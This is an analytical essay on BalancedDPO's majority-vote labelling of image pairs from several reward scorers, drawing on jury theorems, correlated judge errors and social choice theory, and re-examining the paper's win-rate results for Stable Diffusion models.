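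$$\prod_k \left(\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\right)^{s_k}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $x^1$ is the better bet when the sum is positive. The most accurate label therefore comes from a weighted vote with the weights

$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) gives a formula for weighting each vote by the voter's accuracy, as does Shapley's work from about the same time. A scorer with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the other image. BalancedDPO's weighted variant leaves the choice of weights open, and this formula can supply them if each scorer's accuracy has been measured.

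For the three scorers above, the weights are 0.87, 0.44 and 0.27. The last two add up to only 0.71, so they can never outweigh PickScore, and the best rule is to follow PickScore on every pair. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give the general test for three voters: a simple majority beats the best voter if the two smaller weights add up to more than the largest. If the other two scorers were equally accurate, each would need to be right on more than 60.7% of pairs for the majority to beat PickScore. CLIP-H is just above that threshold, but the aesthetics predictor is well below it.

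According to the same paper, adding two voters to an odd-sized panel makes the majority more accurate if their combined weight exceeds that of any single existing member. This holds even if both new voters are less accurate than every existing member. For example, adding voters who are 60% and 65% accurate to three who are 70% accurate raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 79.6%.

BalancedDPO's panel also includes HPS, whose original version scored 66.7% on the Pick-a-Pic test. The next table gives the weights for all four scorers on that test and on Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 test set, for which they used HPSv2 instead of the original HPS.

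| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic accuracy | Weight | HPSv3 test accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 0.87 | 65.6% | 0.65 |
| HPS | 66.7% | 0.69 | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| CLIP | 60.8% | 0.44 | 48.6% | −0.06 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 56.8% | 0.27 | 59.9% | 0.40 |

On Pick-a-Pic, four independent votes with coin flips for ties would be right on 70.1% of pairs, slightly below PickScore alone. Weighting the votes optimally changes only the ties, because PickScore and any one other scorer outweigh the remaining two, while the three others together outweigh PickScore. The best possible rule is therefore to let PickScore break ties, which would give an accuracy of 73.3%. This rule differs from PickScore's own label only when the other three scorers all disagree with it, so the whole gain over PickScore comes from those pairs. They would make up about 11% of all pairs, and the three would be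 right on 63% of them.

Dropping tied pairs would also raise accuracy. About 68% of the pairs would remain, and 79.7% of their labels would be correct. PickScore would be right on 75.5% of the same pairs, so slightly more than half of the improvement from 70.5% would come from removing hard pairs, and the rest from the vote.

On the HPSv3 test set, PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetics predictor are closer in accuracy, and their majority vote would be 69.9% accurate, compared with 65.6% for PickScore alone. But adding CLIP as a fourth vote, with ties broken by coin flip, would lower the panel's accuracy to 64.7%. A scorer with near-chance accuracy makes an equal-vote panel less accurate because it turns many correct 2–1 majorities into ties.

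These figures need some caution. Kirstain and colleagues let both the user and the scorer call a tie, and give half a point when only one of them does. Random guessing scores 56.8% under this rule, the same as the aesthetics predictor, so on this test the predictor may carry no information about which image the user prefers. If its accuracy were 50%, it would in effect pick at random between PickScore and CLIP-H whenever they disagreed, and the majority's accuracy would fall to about 65.7%, the average of those two scorers' accuracies. The test has only 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

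PickScore also has the advantage of having been trained on other choices from the same dataset. The test set used new prompts, but the users, app and image generators were of the same kind as in training. BalancedDPO also labels pairs from Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore may have been trained on the human choices for many of them. Its accuracy on those pairs could therefore exceed 70.5%, in which case outvoting it would reduce the accuracy of the labels even more.

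The best scorer on one test is often not the best on another. Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward outperformed existing scorers in their own human evaluation, yet it got only 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic. Berend and Sapir, in *The Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, call the assumption that the accuracies are known very restrictive. Equal votes avoid relying on the wrong scorer, which is a better argument for them than the jury theorem when a developer has no human labels for the images in question.

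### Errors that several scorers make together

All of these calculations assume independent errors. Image scorers vote separately, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this through common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same lying witness. For scorers, the common cause might be a shared CLIP backbone, similar training images or a feature of the image pair that leads them all to the wrong choice.

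One classical model, from Boland and colleagues in 1989, has voters copy an opinion leader with some probability. Imagine five scorers, each right 65% of the time, and a common judgment that is also right 65% of the time. On half the pairs, all five copy it and act as one voter. On the other half they vote independently and reach 76.5%. Their overall accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.650 + 0.5 \times 0.765 = 0.707.$$

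This halves the gain from voting. If each scorer instead decides separately whether to copy, with a 50% chance of doing so, the majority reaches only 69.3%. When the common judgment is wrong, a scorer is right only if it doesn't copy and gets the pair right by itself, which has a probability of 32.5%. Adding scorers then makes a wrong majority more likely. Seven scorers do slightly worse than five, and the accuracy of a very large panel falls towards 65%, the accuracy of the common judgment. Kaniovski (2008) proves that under another form of positive correlation, by contrast, enlarging a jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that.

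If a shared bias makes all scorers wrong on the same pairs, and these are a share $b$ of the total, the majority's accuracy also cannot exceed $1-b$, however many scorers vote. With $b$ at 30% and each scorer right on 65% of all pairs, three scorers reach 69.0% and five reach 69.8%, close to the 70% limit. Voting can also make labels worse when the bias misleads each scorer only some of the time. On pairs where each scorer is right 40% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of five 31.7%. A high average accuracy can hide such pairs.

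The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for common causes that affect all the voters. Voters are independent once those causes are fixed, but their accuracy varies from case to case, and cases that favour the truth are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more accurate, but instead of approaching 100%, their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are guessing.

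When voters' errors come in clusters, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting the voters into roughly independent blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc by its log-odds as if it were one voter. If two scorers on a panel of four always agree, and each of the four is right 65% of the time, counting both votes gives an accuracy of 68.4%, with ties broken by coin flip. Counting the two as one gives 71.8%, the accuracy of three independent voters.

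### How many independent votes does a panel have?

A common summary of correlated votes is the effective number of independent votes. Mark each error as 1 and each correct choice as 0, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between two scorers' errors. If each scorer's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average error rate of $n$ scorers on a pair has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

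Independent votes would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated panel's average is as noisy as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent voters. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With no correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, and with perfect correlation it is 1. For any positive $\bar\rho$ it can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$, however many voters join. Four scorers with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.5 votes, and with 0.4 as 1.8.

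Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, against 71.8% for the best single model. The correct answer for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent votes. In a simulation that accounted for item difficulty, the majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%.

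On a set of paired chatbot answers, a task closer to choosing between images, the panel reached 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. The best judge also beat the panel on the two other language tasks. Kohli identified the best judge using the same answers used to score it, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but the gaps of 2.5 to 6.5 points are too large for this to explain easily. Using judges from different developers did not guarantee different errors, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the first task, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

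Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on that task and made no difference on the others. Kohli takes this as evidence that better aggregation cannot overcome correlation between the judges' errors. The result on the first task is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges' accuracies lay between 64% and 72%. Weights based on such similar accuracies rarely change the outcome of a vote among nine judges, even if their errors are independent.

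*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving five small open models two different prompts each. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a higher correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were worth 1.4 votes.

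But a panel with more effective votes does not always have a more accurate majority. On the same 400 pairs, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5%, while the three strong judges had 1.4 and were right on 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the strong judges.

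Even with equal accuracies, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can rank two panels the wrong way round. The two copying models for five scorers at 65% are an example:

| | All five copy on the same half of pairs | Each copies separately, half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Effective votes | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy of a very large panel | 82.5% | 65.0% |

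The panel with fewer effective votes is more accurate because half of its votes are fully independent, while the common judgment influences every vote in the other panel. The majority's accuracy depends on which scorers err together on which pairs, and average correlation doesn't show this.

Hossain and colleagues looked for such clusters of errors in their unmodified data. On 104 of the 319 pairs where the majority was wrong, removing one group of judges with correlated errors would have made it right, which shows that a few judges with a common weakness can decide a vote among ten. The count covers only pairs the panel got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many correct majorities the same removals would have overturned.

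These results may not carry over to image scorers in detail. Most of the scorers are much smaller than the language models in these studies, and they learned from different kinds of labels. Measuring the correlation between their errors would also require better human labels than Pick-a-Pic has. Each choice there comes from one user, and a user with unusual taste can cause every scorer to be marked wrong on the same pair. Suppose two scorers each match the general preference on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, but 20% of the recorded choices go against that preference at random. Both scorers would appear to be 68% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.26 entirely because of the labels. Hossain and colleagues found little effect when they reversed up to 10% of their reference labels (the correlation rose from 0.208 to 0.226), but individual taste in images probably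 adds more noise than that.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a voting rule on a small set of trusted examples before using it. For BalancedDPO's four scorers, a developer could focus on the pairs where the other three all oppose PickScore, because those are the only pairs where a majority vote with PickScore as tie-breaker gives a different label from PickScore alone. Several people would judge each pair, and their majority would serve as the correct answer. With 200 such pairs, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a coin flip from the 63% accuracy expected of the three if the scorers erred independently. If the three were right less than half the time, PickScore alone would give more accurate labels.

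## What does a vote decide when the scorers measure different qualities?

The jury theorem assumes that one of the two images is the right choice. That makes sense if the scorers all measure one quality, such as how much people will like the image, with some noise. In that case, a scorer that disagrees with the others has probably made a mistake. But scorers can also measure different qualities. On BalancedDPO's panel, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, LAION-Aesthetics measures beauty, and PickScore and HPS predict general appeal. If CLIP votes for the more faithful image and LAION-Aesthetics votes for the prettier one, both may be right, and the vote decides which quality matters more.

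Tamboli and colleagues treat the scorers in two ways. They describe the majority as a filter for "corner-case" biases, which treats disagreement as error. They also call the scorers "attributes" with conflicting objectives, in which case disagreement is expected and there is nothing to filter out. The jury theorem supports only the first reading, in which all the scorers measure one quality.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has the same divide. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual way of fitting a reward to human comparisons treats people's preferences as noisy estimates of a common truth, although people may disagree because they hold different values. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses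 letting ethical principles, and not only people, vote on an AI system's answers. This is similar to ranking the options in a business decision by several criteria, where an option isn't necessarily right because three of the four criteria favour it.

### One quality or several?

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compares scores with users' choices in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the chosen images had a lower aesthetics score than the rejected image, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score. More than 70% were lower on at least one of the two. According to the paper, this happens because a winning image often excels in one respect and is worse in another.

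However, scorers that all measured one quality, but noisily, would produce almost the same figures. If the aesthetics score were wrong on 48% of pairs and CLIP on 40%, and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 69% of pairs.

In BalancedDPO's training results, a model trained on HPS labels beat the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 89.9% of prompts when HPS did the scoring, but on only 14.5% when LAION-Aesthetics did. If both scorers measured the same quality with random errors, a large gain on one should bring some gain on the other. So the two scorers disagree systematically, at least about the images this training produces.

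When scorers disagree, their scores alone can't show whether the disagreement comes from a bias or from a difference in what they measure. For example, if a scorer consistently gives higher scores to images with strong colour, that is a useful measurement if users want strong colour and a bias if they don't.

### A missing object and three narrow leads

Suppose the prompt asks for a fox beside a grandfather clock. Image A shows both. Image B shows the fox slightly more crisply but has no clock. The scores below are invented. The second-to-last column divides each lead by the scorer's standard deviation, which Tamboli and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

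| Scorer | Image A | Image B | Lead | Lead in standard deviations | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.2710 | 0.2715 | B by 0.0005 | 0.04 | B |
| PickScore | 0.1897 | 0.1900 | B by 0.0003 | 0.03 | B |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 4.486 | 4.492 | B by 0.006 | 0.06 | B |
| CLIP | 0.400 | 0.285 | A by 0.115 | 2.5 | A |

B wins by 3 to 1, and DPO pushes the generator away from the image with the clock as hard as it would after a unanimous vote. B's three leads add up to 0.13 standard deviations, about a twentieth of A's lead on CLIP. (HPS and PickScore also receive the prompt, so the example assumes that the crisper fox makes up for the missing clock on both.)

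The label looks poor even if all four scorers measure one quality, because under the Bradley–Terry model an image with a tiny lead is only slightly more likely than the other to be preferred. In that case, a developer can make the majority more reliable by adding independent scorers. But if the scorers measure different qualities, another scorer for beauty or general appeal would only make it harder for CLIP to change the result.

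Tamboli and colleagues accept that voting loses the size of each lead, but argue that the scorers' scales and distributions differ so much that adding up the leads would require weights that nobody knows. This is a good argument against adding raw scores. It also applies to leads measured in standard deviations, which show how unusual a lead is but not how much users care about it. The size of a standard deviation depends on the images too. If a generator almost never left out an object, CLIP scores would probably vary less, and the same gap would equal more standard deviations.

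Voting still weighs the qualities against each other, at rates nobody chose, because it counts every lead equally, however small. In the fox example, it gives up 2.5 standard deviations of prompt fidelity for 0.13 of everything else, and on another pair it might do the reverse.

A developer can also take the size of a lead into account without comparing scales, by ignoring leads that are small for the scorer that gave them. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model* similarly uses separate cut-offs to select tied pairs, 0.2 for aesthetics and 0.03 for CLIP. If a scorer voted only when one image led by at least 0.1 standard deviations, only CLIP would vote on the fox pair, and A would win. So the difference in scales does not justify counting tiny leads in full.

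Elections have better reasons than scorer votes to ignore the strength of preferences. Voters' comparisons don't reveal it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Voters can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 rates it 0 to pull down the average. Scorers already output numbers, and they don't adjust them in response to the other votes. BalancedDPO therefore discards information that election organisers usually don't have and couldn't fully trust.

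### May's theorem and the choice of panel

The standard argument for majority rule without a correct answer is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It concerns votes between two options in which voters may abstain and the result can be a tie. May proved that simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result and meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity:** if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
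- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it while the others stay put, it wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. Neutrality means that equal numbers give a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote breaks the tie in favor of the option that receives it, and further votes for that option can't undo its win.

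BalancedDPO meets these conditions if tied pairs have no effect on training. If it counts ties as wins for the second image, as one passage of the paper implies, it breaks neutrality.

Anonymity, the requirement that a voting rule treat all voters alike, is harder to justify for scorers than for people. Citizens get equal votes because they have an equal claim to a say, but a scorer such as CLIP has no such claim. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might give up anonymity when some evaluators are more experienced than others or when evaluators influence one another.

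Equal votes also don't give each quality equal weight. Suppose a developer adds a second version of HPS to BalancedDPO's panel, and the two versions always agree. HPS then has two of the five votes, as if it had a weight of 2 on the original panel, and wins whenever at least one other scorer agrees with it. With four versions on a panel of seven, HPS would decide every label. May's conditions would still hold, because the rule treats all seven voters alike.

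Online polls have the same problem when one person votes from several accounts. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this, and majority voting is not. A developer can cause the problem among scorers without bad intent, simply by adding every popular preference model.

Even without duplicates, BalancedDPO's panel has two scorers for general appeal (PickScore and HPS), one for prompt fidelity and one for beauty. When PickScore and HPS agree, the other two can tie them but not outvote them. The choice of scorers therefore determines how much weight each quality gets.

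### Condorcet's principle and other images

Tamboli and colleagues also appeal to two principles from social choice theory. Under Condorcet's principle, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote should win overall. With only two images, this is majority rule, so it adds nothing to May's theorem.

The other principle is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the collective choice between A and B to depend only on how the voters compare A with B, whatever they think of C. Majority labels have this property. It protects a label from the influence of other images, but not from a scorer with an extreme or mistaken opinion of the two images in the pair. Tamboli and colleagues' conclusion that it makes the method robust to outliers therefore doesn't follow.

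Like a vote, the sum of the raw scores labels a pair without depending on other images. The normalized sum that Tamboli and colleagues tested does depend on them, because it divides each score by a standard deviation from the current batch. A different batch can therefore change the winner of the same pair. Using a fixed standard deviation from a large sample would prevent this.

### How three images can form a cycle

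Independence has a cost once there are three images for the same prompt. Suppose three scorers rank them as follows:

| Scorer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | A | B | C |
| LAION-Aesthetics | B | C | A |
| PickScore | C | A | B |

Suppose three scorers rank three images from best to worst. CLIP ranks them A, B, C, PickScore ranks them C, A, B, and LAION-Aesthetics ranks them B, C, A. Each scorer is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

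No single Bradley–Terry reward can represent these labels, since it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Training on all three pairs minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(C)-r(A)\big).$$

The three differences add up to zero and the function is convex, so the minimum is at $r(A)=r(B)=r(C)$. At that point, the gradient from A's win over B raises A's reward by as much as the gradient from its loss to C lowers it. DPO has the same problem because it also gives each image a single implicit reward. Tamboli and colleagues introduced voting to stop opposing gradients from cancelling within a pair, but gradients from different pairs still cancel here.

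BalancedDPO's panel of four scorers can't produce a three-image cycle if ties are left out. Each of the three wins in the cycle would need at least three votes, or nine in total. A scorer with a consistent ranking can vote for at most two of those wins, so four scorers can supply only eight votes. A cycle is possible with four images. If the scorers' rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1. Three-image cycles also become possible if a tie counts as a win for the second image in a pair.

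### From separate labels to one reward

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that such problems extend beyond majority voting. It covers rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If a rule works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only voters' preferences between those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Majority voting meets the last two conditions and isn't a dictatorship, so it can't always produce a ranking.

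The reward implicit in DPO has to form a ranking even when BalancedDPO's labels don't, so fitting one reward to all the labels can destroy the independence that each label had. According to Halpern and colleagues, if a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the majority labels for every pair of answers to a prompt, the reward ranks the answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

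Adding a near copy of C to the three-scorer cycle changes how the reward ranks A and B, which independence is supposed to rule out. Every scorer ranks the copy, D, just below C. B then has two wins, over C and D, while A still has only one, over B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all six labels gives B a reward $\ln 3$ higher than A's, which implies a 75% preference for B, even though A is still the majority choice for that pair.

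Training on majority labels may produce a reward that contradicts even a unanimous vote. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. They prove that any method that produces such a reward from majority labels alone will, on some data, rank an answer below one that every voter considers worse. When no linear reward fits all the labels, the method has to get some of them wrong, and majority labels don't show which votes were unanimous. BalancedDPO's labels also omit this information, since they record a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote in the same way.

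Keeping every vote in the loss doesn't guarantee a better result, because the learned reward can still contradict a unanimous vote. Ge and colleagues prove this for losses that count each voter separately, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as voters, so an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. In their explanation, a limited model prioritizes comparisons that are common or involve large differences, and may sacrifice a close pair to fit them. For linear rewards, they show that the reward agrees with unanimous votes under idealized conditions, including an even spread of comparisons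 over all directions and equal differences between the compared answers.

These proofs show that suitable data can cause the failure, but not how often it happens. They also don't cover networks with many layers, such as image generators.

### Could the training data contain cycles?

Pick-a-Pic has more than 500,000 examples for about 35,000 prompts, or roughly 14 per prompt. Exact cycles are still unlikely, because the app replaced only the losing image after each choice. If each replacement was a new image, the comparisons in a session never formed a closed loop, and a single reward could fit any set of labels on them.

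However, a generator doesn't learn about each image separately. One pair might compare a faithful but plain image with a prettier one, and other pairs might compare each of these types with a more dramatic image. The majority labels could then form a cycle among the types even if no image appears in more than one pair.

Exact cycles are more likely when a developer generates several images for each prompt and labels every pair. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) says that modern pipelines commonly generate several candidates per prompt and score them with reward models. If three scorers ranked three images independently and at random, they would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Ten images contain 120 groups of three, so a prompt with ten images would have about 6.7 such cycles on average. Real scorers probably agree more often than random rankings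 do, which would make cycles rarer.

How to handle a cycle also depends on what the scorers measure. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in AI-generated preference labels as signs of error and tries to remove the comparisons that appear in the most cycles. This makes sense if there is one true ranking and some labels are wrong. In the example with CLIP, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, all the labels belong to a single cycle, so the method has no basis for choosing which one to remove.

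If the scorers measure different qualities, there may be no error to remove. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called a maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability so that no other set of probabilities beats it on average in majority votes. In the three-image cycle, each image gets a probability of one third. This suits a generator, which already produces images at random. Equal rewards in DPO don't have the same effect, because they leave the three images in the reference model's original proportions.

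## What did the main experiment with majority-vote labels find?

A generator trained on majority-vote labels scored higher than the untuned model on all four scorers, and nearly always beat a generator trained on human choices. But most of this advantage disappeared when Tamboli and colleagues stopped refreshing the reference model. The evaluation used only the four scorers that had supplied the labels, so it can't show whether people would prefer the images.

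### How the test worked

The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5. BalancedDPO's main rival was Diffusion-DPO, which learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users instead of the scorers' votes.

The test prompts came from three collections: Pick-a-Pic's validation set, HPD (the dataset behind HPSv2) and PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts that test skills such as counting objects and rendering words. A text classifier screened out unsafe prompts. Each model made five images per prompt. For each scorer, Tamboli and colleagues compared the two models' highest-scoring images, and the model with the higher score won the prompt.

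This procedure lets a model win on CLIP with one image and on aesthetics with another, so winning on all four scorers doesn't mean that any single image is better on all four. It also magnifies small differences. If scores follow a normal distribution, an improvement that would win 60% of single-image comparisons wins about 65% of best-of-five comparisons. A model can also win by being less consistent. If two models have the same average score but one model's scores vary 10% more, that model wins about 55% of the time.

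### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Each number is the percentage of prompts won by the first model named in the row.

| Test prompts | Comparison | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO vs untuned | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| Pick-a-Pic | BalancedDPO vs untuned | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | BalancedDPO vs Diffusion-DPO | 73.1 | 73.4 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
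| PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO vs untuned | 67.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| PartiPrompts | BalancedDPO vs untuned | 70.1 | 65.2 | 56.3 | 62.2 |
| PartiPrompts | BalancedDPO vs Diffusion-DPO | 61.2 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
| HPD | Diffusion-DPO vs untuned | 74.0 | 50.7 | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| HPD | BalancedDPO vs untuned | 72.7 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| HPD | BalancedDPO vs Diffusion-DPO | 57.3 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 60.0 |

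Tamboli and colleagues don't say how many prompts remained after the safety screening, but their percentages are precise enough to infer likely counts from. All twelve Pick-a-Pic percentages fit whole numbers of wins out of 297 (85.19%, for example, is 253 wins). The PartiPrompts percentages fit 1,129 prompts, and the HPD percentages fit 150.

With 297 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the HPS result and 5 to 6 points for the other three. BalancedDPO's wins over the untuned model are therefore too large to be due to the choice of prompts. Diffusion-DPO's 52.9% on aesthetics could easily be due to chance, and so could its one lead over BalancedDPO, 111 wins to 109 on HPS with HPD prompts. These margins cover only the choice of prompts. Training again with a different random seed might give different results, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

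BalancedDPO's advantage is largest on prompts like those it trained on. Averaged over the four scorers, its win rate against the untuned model exceeds Diffusion-DPO's by 15.1 points on Pick-a-Pic, 10.3 on HPD and 7.1 on PartiPrompts.

### Results on other generators

Tamboli and colleagues repeated the comparison on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD3-Medium, a newer transformer-based model. The next table gives win rates against the untuned version of each generator.

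| Generator | Test prompts | Training | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic | BalancedDPO | 98 | 88 | 62 | 44 |
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO | 78 | 59 | 45 | 21 |
| SDXL | PartiPrompts | BalancedDPO | 96 | 94 | 76 | 66 |
| SDXL | PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO | 76 | 58 | 52 | 26 |
| SDXL | HPD | BalancedDPO | 97 | 78 | 50 | 42 |
| SDXL | HPD | Diffusion-DPO | 78 | 55 | 38 | 14 |
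| SD 2.1 | Pick-a-Pic | BalancedDPO | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| SD 2.1 | Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO | 57.3 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 45.7 |
| SD3-Medium | PartiPrompts | BalancedDPO | 62.2 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| SD3-Medium | PartiPrompts | Diffusion-DPO | 55.4 | 52.1 | 49.9 | 44.3 |

On SDXL, BalancedDPO beats the untuned model on HPS for nearly every prompt but loses to it on aesthetics in two of the three prompt sets. The figures are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 prompts per set and a margin of error of about 10 points. Either loss alone could therefore be chance, but together they amount to 86 wins in 200, which is two standard errors below half. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a stronger version of this pattern, very high HPS with lower aesthetics, when it was trained on HPS labels alone.

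BalancedDPO beats Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics for 81% to 93% of SDXL prompts, partly because Diffusion-DPO itself beats untuned SDXL on only 14% to 26%. Tamboli and colleagues write that Diffusion-DPO is consistently preferred to untuned SDXL, which is wrong for aesthetics and for two of the three PickScore results. They also mention that human judges in the original Diffusion-DPO study found that it significantly improved SDXL's visual appeal. Either the Diffusion-DPO model in this comparison is worse than the original, or the aesthetics scorer doesn't reward what those judges liked.

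The gains on SD 2.1 and SD3-Medium are smaller but more even. Compared directly with Diffusion-DPO on SD 2.1, BalancedDPO wins between 65.7% and 70.0% of prompts on three scorers, but only 53.7% on HPS. If the test used 300 prompts, as the figures suggest, the HPS result is within the margin of error of an even split. The SD3 test reportedly used 500 captions, so every win rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but 11 of the 12 are not. They may be averages, but the paper doesn't explain them. The SD3 experiment was added in the 2026 version in response to "concerns regarding the modernity of diffusion backbones", so a journal reviewer probably asked for it.

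### How much the scores rose

Narrow and large wins count equally toward a win rate. Tamboli and colleagues also report average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which show how far the scores moved. The table gives each gain over the untuned model in standard deviations of that model's scores.

| Scorer | Untuned average | BalancedDPO average | Standard deviation | BalancedDPO gain, in standard deviations | Diffusion-DPO gain, in standard deviations |
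|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.2708 | 0.2745 | 0.0130 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.3686 | 0.3771 | 0.0461 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PickScore | 0.1897 | 0.1899 | 0.0086 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 4.4860 | 4.5034 | 0.1049 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

All four gains are small compared with the normal spread of scores. Small gains can still produce high win rates because scores vary a lot between prompts and the test compares models on the same prompt. Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may look incremental, but call them significant because raising several scores at once is difficult. It is unclear whether a user could see a difference of this size.

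The PickScore result is still hard to explain. If the differences between the two models were normally distributed, a 64.3% win rate with an average gain of 0.0002 would require a standard deviation of only about 0.0005. Yet the paper's sample images include a prompt where one model has a PickScore of 0.19 and another has 0.21. More likely, BalancedDPO has many narrow wins on PickScore and fewer but larger losses, or the averages and win rates come from different images. If the first explanation is right, the win rate makes the improvement look more reliable than it is.

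### Comparison with single scorers and other combinations

Tamboli and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each scorer's labels separately and tried three other ways to combine the scorers: picking one at random for each training step, adding the raw scores, and adding normalized scores. The table shows win rates against the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Source of labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics | Average |
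|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 | 52.7 |
| CLIP | 11.5 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 80.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 57.6 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 48.2 |
| Random scorer | 83.8 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 38.0 | 56.8 |
| Raw sum | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| Normalized sum | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 62.3 |
| Majority vote (BalancedDPO) | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 74.3 |

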